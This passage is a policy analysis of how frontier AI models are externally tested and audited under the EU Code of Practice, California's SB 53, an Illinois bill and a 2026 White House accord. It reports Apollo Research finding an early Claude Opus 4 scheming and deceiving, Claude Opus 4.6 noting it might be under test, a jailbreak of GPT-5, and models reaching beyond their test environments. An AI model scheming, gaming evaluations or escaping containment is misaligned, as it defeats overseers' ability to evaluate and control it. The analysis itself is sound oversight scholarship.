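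Developers usually choose their outside testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that access to non-public information typically depends on one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. A tester that wants to be invited back has a reason to please the developer, even if no one asks it to. METR has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although OpenAI and Anthropic have given it free model access and computing credits.

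Government institutes are more financially independent of developers because taxpayers fund them. The UK's AI Security Institute has focused on systems likely to match or surpass the state of the art, and argues that state bodies have expertise in assessing national-security risks that others lack. But it still depends on developers to give it access to their models before release.

The British institute's work on GPT-5 is among the stronger examples of external access, since it included versions of the model that don't refuse requests. METR could read GPT-5's reasoning as well as its answers, which makes it easier to notice signs that a model is treating a task as a possible test. Both had access that would count as adequate for many purposes under the Code. Neither the American pledges nor SB 53 required such access.

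Several documented test periods were shorter than the Code's 20 business days. The outside groups that attacked ChatGPT's connectors had two weeks, about half that. On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models, whereas GPT-4's testers had had six months (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*). OpenAI answered that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automation, and had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It released o3 five days after the report. METR wrote that it had tested o3 in "a relatively short time", using only simple software to help the model act, and that more effort would probably produce higher scores.

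OpenAI's answer is reasonable for existing tests, since a computer can run thousands of questions overnight. Automation helps less when testers see something odd and have to design a new experiment to explain it, as happened with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, received one version on 24 January 2026 and another two days later. According to the system card, Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour proved little. Apollo expected better experiments to take a significant amount of time, and it gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model on 5 February, relying on its other evidence, and included Apollo's explanation in the card.

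Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing this much detail, which no American rule required. The sentence "Apollo Research tested the model before release" would probably have satisfied SB 53, but a reader who saw only that sentence would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

American federal policy has also moved towards shorter periods. The 2026 executive order provides for 30 days of government access, or about 21 business days, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The article cites a consultant who said the president postponed signing that draft after industry objected.

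When METR published its report on GPT-5 in August 2025, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had required the right to review and approve the text because METR had seen confidential information. METR added that this was not true of the other reports on its website. Developers want more control over what testers publish when they give them more access, so the testers who know the most may have the least freedom to publish what they find.

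Under the Code, signatories attach any available reports from outside evaluators to the Model Report they send to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The evaluators keep control over publication, so the regulator may read criticism that the public doesn't see, but an overly broad confidentiality agreement could keep a report from both the regulator and the public.

None of the texts gives an outside tester a veto over a model's release. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* explains that, under the Code, the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and then decides whether to proceed. The company must consider an adverse report when making that decision.

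The clearest test of this came in May 2025. Apollo examined an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised against deploying it, internally or externally, because of how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic published the advice in its system card, attributed the findings largely to the early versions' obedience to harmful system prompts, and released a later, repaired version. Apollo's warning was useful, but Anthropic itself judged whether the repair had addressed it. OpenAI likewise decided for itself how much the British institute's jailbreak of GPT-5 mattered.

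There are good arguments against a veto. Outside testers make mistakes, often see unfinished versions, and lose nothing from a delay. A veto would also give developers a stronger reason to choose lenient testers. A weaker rule would avoid many of these problems by requiring a company whose tester advised against release to publish the advice and its reply before releasing the model. Anthropic voluntarily did roughly that with Opus 4.

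### Testing a model and auditing a company

An outside group may correctly find that a model can't help a novice make a biological weapon. The public may still need an audit of the developer to learn whether its staff are using a more capable model, whether a thief could copy that model, or whether managers have overruled the safety team.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep and secure access to non-public information. They want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended system behaviour, poor information security, and wider social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine software, computing hardware and governance together, because an accurate test of one component can still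 give a false picture of the whole.

The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs, to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly speak about a particular system. The paper treats this as the peak of current practice and recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI.
- AAL-2 involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
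- At AAL-3, auditors would take still fewer assumptions for granted.
- At AAL-4, they could rule out materially significant deception by the company.

The two highest levels are not yet feasible, so by the paper's standards, even the best outside assessments as of January 2026 required taking much on the company's word.

The paper's remedies correspond fairly closely to the parts of independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and observe waiting periods when staff move between auditing and industry. The paper also calls for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine, and for a body to oversee auditors, like the one that oversees accounting firms in the United States. Audit findings would lapse when their assumptions no longer held, because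 a change to a model can make a conclusion misleading within days.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems, including METR and Apollo. Demand for these organisations' services would grow if governments adopted the paper's recommendations, which is a reason for some caution about them. This matters less for the paper's description of current practice, because these contributors know from experience what access developers grant.

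The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own trade body, is more guarded about outside assessment. Its *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) treats such assessment as a complement to a company's internal safety processes that can't replace them, and excludes broader auditing and regulatory compliance checks from its scope. The report's point about internal knowledge is fair, since a company's staff know its systems better than outsiders can. But outside scrutiny is most useful where those staff have an incentive to be optimistic.

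From 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of developers' compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version that passed its first chamber, prohibits the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The developer can pay the auditor but can't make the fee depend on the result. The auditor gets all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer published, though the developer may insist on review at its offices and restrict note-taking. The audit report must describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, any material departures from the law and the state of the developer's internal controls.

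These rules are stronger on access and payment than anything else in American law, but the auditor mostly checks whether a company followed its own framework and does not have to run the model. A clean report would therefore show only that the developer kept its commitments, even if it made few. The bill also calls for audits consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards, but auditors of frontier models are still developing theirs.

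The public will see the report only after the developer has redacted it, and apparently the state will too. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes that no provision gives a state body an explicit right to the unredacted report. Developers may redact on the same grounds as in California. According to the Illinois General Assembly text, a developer that fails to have the audit done or breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million, or up to $3 million for a later violation. A critical audit could therefore give the Attorney General useful evidence of a breach.

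Legislators disagreed more about who could perform audits than about whether to have them. Illinois lawmaker Daniel Didech pointed to small specialist firms and the large international accounting firms, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, and amendments later clarified the auditors' qualifications after Anthropic and others raised concerns. Brundage and colleagues are less confident about capacity, and list rapidly increasing the number of auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges. An accounting firm can check whether a committee met and signed a form, but judging the quality of a biological evaluation takes people who could have run it, and developers employ many of them.

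Other proposals would go further. A discussion draft in Congress would have the federal government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers, DLA Piper reports, and Virginia has told officials to study a similar scheme. A Massachusetts proposal would require independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of developers' models every four months, which is closer to repeated model testing than to the Illinois compliance audit. Anthropic disagrees with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

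### The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, have an "independent external auditor or evaluator" assess the controls, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole process. The accord followed incidents in which models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached beyond their test environments. It creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

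The accord gave no dates. On 3 December the White House announced that each company would hire its external auditor by 31 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). No deadline applies to the auditor's work.

It isn't clear what the auditors are supposed to do. In Mascellino's account, they assess whether the company's controls are working, which is an audit. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes them as assessing whether AI systems work as their designers intended, which sounds more like testing a model. Under the December statement, in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, companies hire an auditor "to monitor model safety", which suggests continuous work. A company could defend any of these interpretations, but they differ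 greatly in cost and in how much they would reveal.

| Part of independence | EU Code, outside evaluators | Illinois, auditors from 2028 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice and payment | Developer chooses; no financial dependence | Developer chooses; no financial interest, and no fee tied to the result | Developer hires; independence undefined |
| Access | Comparable to internal test teams | All materials reasonably necessary | Undefined |
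| Time | At least 20 business days for most tests | Yearly, with no minimum length | No date for finishing |
| Publication | Evaluator controls its findings, within confidentiality terms | Developer publishes a redacted report within 30 days | Undefined |
| Effect of a bad result | Developer weighs it before release | Possible evidence for the Attorney General | Board committee to ensure fixes; no link to release |

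The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their controls in place, a month after they are due to hire the people who will assess those controls. An auditor hired before the standards are in place could help make them stricter, but would then be judging rules it had helped to write. Under the accord, the companies also meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, so they may largely decide what their auditors check.

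The accord accepts an "evaluator" as well as an auditor, so a company could plausibly meet the deadline by naming an organisation that already tests its models and changing nothing else. Another company could meet the deadline by giving a new firm the access and independence that Brundage and colleagues recommend for AAL-2. Outsiders could distinguish the two arrangements only if the companies published their auditors' terms of engagement.

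## Systemic risk and catastrophic risk

Even independent outside testers mostly examine risks that the developer has already listed. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the third draft of the EU's Code did not require outside assessors to check whether the company had left a risk off its list.

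Two legal terms strongly influence what goes on the list. The EU's AI Act requires providers to assess and mitigate "systemic risk", whose definition is broad and contains no numbers. California's SB 53 uses "catastrophic risk", whose definition includes numerical thresholds and covers fewer kinds of harm.

### The EU definition, clause by clause

The EU AI Act defines "systemic risk" in paragraph 65 of *Article 3*, which the European Commission publishes online. The definition builds on the Act's general definition of "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. The general definition sets no minimum for either, so a very unlikely disaster can qualify.

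The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that "match or exceed" those recorded in the most advanced models. Because matching is enough, a company can't avoid the definition by showing that a rival's model could already do the same damage.

The Act leaves unclear how strictly to read "specific." On a strict reading, a risk is specific to these capabilities only if weaker models don't create it. Biased screening of job applications would then fall outside the definition, since a small, old model can do that too. On a looser reading, a risk is specific if the capabilities make it substantially worse. Bias might then qualify if employers trust a more capable model with more decisions.

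The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. The Act does not quantify "significant". Read literally, this requirement would exclude an attack that did all its damage in Brazil, even if the attacker used a model sold in Europe.

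Finally, the risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which means through the businesses that build on the model and their customers. This fits a flaw that thousands of products inherit from one model better than it fits a biological weapon, since an attacker with one chatbot account may not need a value chain. Biological weapons still clearly count, because Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists them. But the recital also lists harmful bias and discrimination, disinformation, harm to privacy, and chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

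### Which models the duties cover

A provider can find out whether it has duties without working through that definition. The European Commission's *Article 51* classifies a model with high-impact capabilities as having systemic risk, and the law presumes such capabilities when training compute exceeds 10^25 operations. *Article 52* gives the provider two weeks to notify the Commission once the model meets this condition, or once the provider knows that it will.

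The provider can contest the presumption by arguing in its notification that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk. The European Commission accepts in its FAQ that this can include an argument that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. The duties apply from the moment the model crosses the threshold, even while the Commission considers the argument, and end only if the Commission accepts it and notifies the provider. A company that waits for an answer before testing its model therefore risks breaching them.

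The compute threshold is fixed, but the definition changes as the best models improve. A model trained in 2026 with 2 × 10^25 operations may be far behind the frontier, so the law presumes capabilities that the model probably lacks. In a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the Code's drafting chairs suggested that the Commission address this by raising the threshold, creating a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption, and exploring measures other than computing power. They also asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

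Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but the text in force on 27 July 2026 still had the original figure. The Commission's research arm published six reports in October 2025 on subjects including compute thresholds, safety benchmarks and a model's reach, according to MLex's *EU publishes studies on AI models' capabilities, categorization, risk evaluation* (2025).

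The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The model must have capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of models with high-impact capabilities. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act lists the criteria, which include the model's autonomy, its tools and its number of users. The annex presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to the model. Reaching that number may not be enough for designation, because *Recital 111* calls for an overall assessment of the criteria. A provider with new reasons can ask for a reassessment six months after designation.

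Designation by impact is hard to reconcile with the strict reading of "specific". Suppose the Commission designated a mediocre model because half of Europe's customer-service software ran on it. Its provider would have to assess systemic risks, but under the strict reading there would be none, because no risk can be specific to capabilities the model lacks. Either the power to designate by impact achieves very little, or "specific" has a looser meaning.

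The presumption and the designation power therefore determine which providers have duties, but not which risks they must assess. The Commission has published guidelines on the scope of the duties, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

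California has no counterpart to either procedure. Its law defines a frontier model partly by a threshold of 10^26 operations, so a developer can't exempt a model above the threshold by arguing that it is harmless, and officials can't add a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous.

### The Code's four risks and the process for finding others

The Code takes its five types of risk from the Act: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then names four specific risks that signatories must always assess.

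- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks** come from enabling attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to obtain.
- **Loss of control** means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence** means enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation** means enabling the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The targets are large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions.

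To find other risks, a signatory first compiles a list of candidates from the five types, drawing on examples such as privacy, non-discrimination, public mental health, the environment, democratic processes and concentration of power. It considers what might cause each one, including the model's capabilities, tendencies such as discriminatory bias, and circumstances such as the number of users. It also checks each candidate against three "essential characteristics", which restate the clauses of Article 3(65). Other characteristics, such as how quickly the harm could happen and whether it is reversible, also inform the decision. The signatory then writes scenarios showing how each identified risk could cause harm.

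A company could list discrimination as a candidate risk, observe that weaker models discriminate too, conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities, and analyse it no further. The Code calls for good faith where its list of risks is in doubt, and the AI Office could object, but the company makes the first decision. The company can't dismiss cyber offence this way, because it must analyse that risk before concluding that it is acceptable, even if it thinks its model is bad at hacking.

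### The dispute over fundamental rights

Discrimination was originally one of the Code's named risks. The first draft, in late 2024, listed it as "large-scale" discrimination. CDT (2024) argued in a submission on that draft that the qualifier was unnecessary and that the description should be broader.

The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one, as Tech Policy Press reported. The optional list also included privacy. Providers were to consider reasonably foreseeable optional risks, and to select them for further assessment only if they were specific to high-impact capabilities.

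The drafters relied on the strict reading of "specific" and also argued that other laws dealt with these risks better. They pointed to the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

CDT replied by going through each of those laws. The AI Act's other rules apply to finished systems, and a product built on a very powerful model may not fall into any regulated category. If it does, its maker must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by providing technical information, and these may not include bias that comes from the underlying model. How the GDPR applies to models was still under discussion and depended on the case. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital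 Markets Act covers only designated "gatekeepers" and doesn't require them to assess effects on fundamental rights.

CDT also disputed the claim that bias is unrelated to advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African-American English better but were also more prejudiced against it. This is evidence that bias isn't only a weakness of less capable models, although one line of research on one dialect can't show that discrimination in general grows with capability.

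Some of the Act's negotiators sided with the critics. Fortune (2025) reported that, in a letter to the Commission, they called the change "dangerous, undemocratic" and said the draft wrongly presented mandatory duties as "entirely voluntary". They also worried that the Commission might be trying to please the Trump administration, at a time when American AI companies had stepped up their lobbying. However, the strict reading can be explained without that motive. The chairs defended it publicly after the Code was finished, and the wording of Article 3(65) gives it real support.

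*Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter, objected that the draft had also downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. These risks are hard to classify under the strict reading, because the harm is severe and widespread but doesn't require a frontier model.

Some developers thought the compulsory list was already too long. Hugging Face hosts openly available models, and its comments, *EU AI Act*, described loss of control as "closer to a science-fiction scenario" than to a plausible hazard. The comments also argued that smaller and open developers had no established scientific method for showing that they had checked for it. The science-fiction comparison is less convincing now, because several leading developers' models reached beyond their test environments in 2026. The concern about methods remains more credible, since even Apollo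 Research gave no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

The final Code met some of the critics' demands. Fundamental rights are one of its five types of risk, and signatories "will draw upon" a list of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy and both kinds of abusive imagery. The Code also kept the requirement that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, so companies must consider discrimination but can still decline to assess it further.

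The drafters had the better argument about the wording, because "specific" has to exclude something, but the critics were more persuasive about what other laws leave uncovered. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, so a provider may have to report a kind of harm that it never had to assess.

### California's catastrophic risk

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) sets out the state's definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer, by developing, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will materially contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

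The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evades the control of its developer or user

Late amendments added several exclusions. A fall in share prices doesn't count as property damage. Lawful activity by the federal government is exempt, and so is harm involving other software if the model didn't materially contribute to it. The definition also leaves out risk from information that is publicly available elsewhere "in a substantially similar form".

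That last exclusion leaves considerable room for argument. Suppose a model combines facts from twenty published papers into a clear laboratory procedure for making a toxin, and the procedure itself wasn't public. A developer could argue that the information was already available in a similar form. A prosecutor could reply that combining it was the expert-level help the law was meant to cover. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, but the definition doesn't settle the question.

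SB 53's numerical thresholds are less open to interpretation than the EU's term "significant impact", but developers must still decide which incidents are foreseeable and how likely one must be before the risk is "material". The law gives no minimum probability, so one developer could ignore a one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion-dollar loss while another treats the same chance as material.

### A large cyberattack and a manipulated election

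A cyberattack on a European payments company that caused $800 million in damage and injured nobody would very probably count as cyber offence under the Code if a frontier model did much of the skilled work. The Code sets no minimum loss, so a signatory would have to assess the risk of such attacks before release. The signatory could still dispute whether the attack was "sophisticated", or whether the model made much difference to the attackers.

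The same attack falls short of California's damage threshold. If the victim's shares also lost $500 million in value, the damage counted under the law would still be $800 million. Three separate attacks costing $800 million each probably wouldn't meet the threshold either, because the damage must come from one incident.

But the definition concerns risk, so the loss the developer could have foreseen matters most. If the same capability could plausibly cause a loss of $3 billion, the developer should treat it as a possible catastrophic risk even though the actual attack cost less. The cyberattack clause, unlike the EU definition, applies only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it wouldn't cover the attack if a criminal directed every step, however much damage resulted.

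Suppose a political group uses a model to hold millions of private conversations with voters. The model adapts its arguments to each person's fears and invents facts where they help, and the group narrowly wins a national election. The Code's definition of harmful manipulation covers this almost exactly. It is less clear whether the definition would cover milder cases, such as a campaign that made accurate but highly personalised arguments, because a company could reasonably deny that this involved any "distortion" of people's beliefs.

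California's definition of catastrophic risk does not cover a model that wins votes by deception, because nobody dies or loses property and the conduct is not on the definition's list. A developer that follows only this definition can leave political manipulation out of its framework. Manipulation for money might be covered, because the committee's text includes "theft by false pretense". A model that committed fraud on its own could qualify if one incident cost more than $1 billion.

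### What the companies' frameworks covered

The Future of Life Institute compared company frameworks in force in autumn 2025, shortly after the Code was published and before SB 53 took effect. The table compares these frameworks with the Code's four risks.

| Company and date of framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Covered | Under evaluation | Partly, through autonomous AI research | Left out as not well enough understood |
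| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical tracked; nuclear and radiological under research | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; long-range autonomy under research | Not tracked |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Covered | Covered | AI research covered; misalignment exploratory | Covered |
| Meta, July 2025 | Chemical and biological | Covered | Not among its most urgent outcomes | Not among its most urgent outcomes |
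| xAI, August 2025 | Biological and chemical | Covered | Covered | Deception of users, as a tendency of the model |

The institute found no public framework from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Z.ai. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, had promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments.

Every published framework covers biological and chemical weapons and, in some form, cyberattacks. The companies agreed much less about the other two risks. None of the five listed discrimination or privacy among its main categories, although the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights.

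Their definitions of severity differed even more. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial figure is at least a hundred times California's. The difference may matter little for biological weapons, because a model that could help kill 60 people might well help kill thousands. It matters more for cyberattacks, because many could cause $2 billion in damage, far less than OpenAI's figure. Thresholds based on that figure could therefore miss some risks that California's definition covers.

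Meta asked whether its model could "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome and whether the threat was "net new". This test is reasonable because withholding a model achieves little if anyone can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company applied it strictly, the test would constrain only the first developer to reach a dangerous capability. The AI Act avoids this by also covering models that only match the most advanced ones. That wording applies to Meta even though the company didn't sign the Code.

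### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion and Google added manipulation

OpenAI's first safety framework, published in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside cybersecurity, CBRN threats and model autonomy. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in these four categories in 2024, the model scored above "low" only in persuasion, and did so narrowly.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework removed persuasion as a risk category. The company said it would instead address it through its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, through limits on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and through investigations of misuse. These measures may well be useful, because an investigation can find an influence campaign that no laboratory test would have predicted, and much of the danger depends on who is using the model and how many people they reach.

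Usage rules and investigations are not a substitute for testing before release. The rules restrict what customers may do, and investigators usually start work after someone has broken them, so OpenAI can't use either to find out whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last. Persuasion also fit poorly in a framework that measured harm in thousands of deaths and hundreds of billions of dollars, because a stolen election might cause neither.

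Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability threshold for manipulation on 22 September 2025. This "critical capability level" covered models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, where the expected harm would be severe. Google presented the addition as a way to put its research on manipulation into practice. In its framework, Google attributed its overall choice of risk areas to "early research" on where severe harm was most likely, but did not describe a formal selection method.

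Google added the category "harmful manipulation" about ten weeks after the Commission published the Code, which Google signed. The timing suggests that the Code had some influence, as does the category's name, which is a phrase from the Code. But Google had already been researching the subject and might have added the category anyway.

Anthropic also justified its choice by saying that, after consulting experts, it had concluded that the dangers of highly persuasive models were "not yet sufficiently understood to include in the current commitments". That is a fair description of the science, but the Code invokes the precautionary principle for risks that scientists can't yet fully assess, and it puts manipulation on the compulsory list.

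When OpenAI dropped persuasion, no binding rule required a company to test for it. The Seoul commitments let each signatory choose which risks to cover, and the EU's duties didn't apply until that August. OpenAI removed a safeguard, but it didn't misread a legal term. Google's addition went beyond what the narrowest reading of the Seoul commitments required. It strengthened Google's written policy, and it also strengthened practice if Google ran serious tests under the new heading.

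These were the companies' positions in 2025, and later versions of their frameworks may differ. Their legal position has changed, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code and the Commission can now enforce the duties behind it. A signatory must assess new models with systemic risk for harmful manipulation, even if its public safety framework omits this risk.

### One framework or two

A company in that position can add the missing risks to its safety framework, or it can write a separate document for regulators. Anthropic wrote a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to address SB 53 and other legal requirements. It published the framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers good practice, which may go further than the law or differ from it.

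Anthropic described the compliance framework as covering CBRN threats, cyber offence, sabotage by AI and loss of control, with tiers for assessing models against these risks. The framework was broader than Anthropic's voluntary policy of May 2025 in at least one respect, because that policy had listed cyber operations as an emerging category still under evaluation. Anthropic's announcement didn't mention manipulation, which the EU requires companies to assess but California doesn't.

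A framework for the EU also has to answer questions that a voluntary policy can leave out. Under the Code, a signatory must:

- say when it will run quick tests during a model's life, and justify those points
- estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached
- explain whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and if so by what process
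- state who is responsible for managing each systemic risk
- keep a numbered and dated record of changes, with reasons

The company must have the framework confirmed at least two weeks before it places the model on the market. A forecast of when models will reach the next risk tier is particularly useful to a regulator, but most companies would probably prefer not to publish one.

METR's sample framework covers the four named risks and "any additional systemic risks specific to the model's capabilities". Its explanation of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights, but a company that copied the template would have to decide whether discrimination was one of the additional risks.

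Separate documents have some advantages. Regulators get a text that uses the law's terms, and the company can experiment in its voluntary policy without making every idea a legal commitment.

The disadvantage is that a company's strongest promises may end up in the document with the least legal force. If the compliance document is the framework that SB 53 requires a company to follow, that requirement doesn't cover promises made only in the voluntary policy. California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk still applies to the voluntary policy, but a company that openly abandons a promise hasn't necessarily made a false statement.

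Splitting the documents also affects what the public can read. California's publication rule is broader than the Code's, so a company that used one document for both would have to publish its approach to manipulation. A company with a separate EU document could send the full manipulation section to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. Outsiders might then see no mention of manipulation in the public framework and wrongly conclude that the company had never assessed it.

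## Intolerable and acceptable risk

Once a developer has chosen which risks to assess, it has to decide how much of each it will accept. The Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice both require that decision, but neither specifies an acceptable level.

The UK government announced that companies at Seoul had agreed to outline in their frameworks when severe risks, unless adequately mitigated, would be "deemed intolerable". In the most extreme circumstances, a company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations couldn't keep a risk below that threshold. The law firm Freshfields took the pledge to mean that each company decides for itself which risks are intolerable. That is surely right, since the companies promised only to take input from governments and others "as appropriate". Companies can also keep the pledge without stating a probability of harm, because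 a footnote to the commitments lets them define thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, the setting in which people use the model, or other factors, provided someone can assess whether the model has crossed them.

METR compared twelve policies in March 2025 and found conditions for halting development in eight of them. The other four belonged to Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI, which had all signed the pledge at Seoul. A company that promises only to withhold a release has kept half of that pledge, because it can keep training the model and using it in-house.

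Under the Code's fourth commitment, reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determine whether a model's risks are acceptable, and then decide whether to continue developing, selling or using the model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to define measurable tiers for each of the four named risks. The tiers must be based mainly on capabilities and include at least one that the company's model has not reached. The company may add estimates of risk. It must also leave a safety margin for weak tests and for improvements after release, and it can't proceed while it judges the risk unacceptable.

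The Code prescribes how companies must define acceptable risk but lets them choose the level. A signatory could set its highest risk tier far beyond any model it expects to build, and the AI Office would then have to argue that the tier was inappropriate. Still, the Code seems to have changed what companies write. Google DeepMind (2025) announced in its September 2025 update, which added manipulation, that its framework now described "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". OpenAI's later framework for regulators has a section with the same title as the Code's fourth commitment.

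### From a harm to a safeguard

Most developers separate intolerable from acceptable risk using capability thresholds, which they set in four steps. They describe how a harm could happen, identify the ability a model would need to cause it, choose a test as a proxy for that ability, and decide which safeguards a positive result triggers.

Biological weapons are the most developed case. In a typical scenario, someone with a science degree wants to release a dangerous pathogen and has found the relevant papers, but their experiments keep failing because the papers omit much of what experienced laboratory workers know from practice. A model that could diagnose each failure would take the place of an experienced colleague.

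The second step is to turn that story into a threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and defines each "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow one of them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* contain similar thresholds. The table compares the three, with Google's wording as summarised in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a staff member of GovAI, an AI governance research centre.

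| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Non-novel chemical or biological weapons production | Tier 2 for CBRN risks | Critical capability level for CBRN |
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Actors with low to medium resources |
| What the help makes possible | Making or obtaining, and deploying, weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | A material risk of attacks that cause severe harm |
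| What has to follow | Protections at least as strong as those Anthropic introduced in 2025 | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level | Safeguards that bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level, with a written safety case, and adequate security |

The three thresholds describe a similar person receiving similar help, but they differ more on how severe the resulting harm must be. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as "fundamental destabilization of global systems", and explicitly declines to adopt a statutory definition. OpenAI's governance framework includes California's figures for deaths and damage. Google has two CBRN levels, one for "significant" harm and one for "severe" harm, and the GovAI reviewer found no explanation of how they differ in practice. The two levels are otherwise nearly identical, so Google's staff have to interpret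 these undefined adjectives to decide which level a model has reached.

OpenAI also states the baseline it compares the model with, which is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. Fixing the baseline matters because if a company compared each model with the best one already on sale, every release might add only a little help, and a series of releases could together enable novices to make a weapon without any single model crossing the threshold. Anthropic also fixes a baseline for its higher biological threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon. It compares the model with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

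No company can ethically test whether its model helps a novice to release a pathogen, so the third step relies on substitutes, such as questions on laboratory troubleshooting or the uplift studies described earlier. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have reached a new tier. Some of these tests can rule out a capability, but a high score doesn't prove that the model has it. OpenAI then reviews expert red teaming and outside evaluations before making what it calls a holistic judgement.

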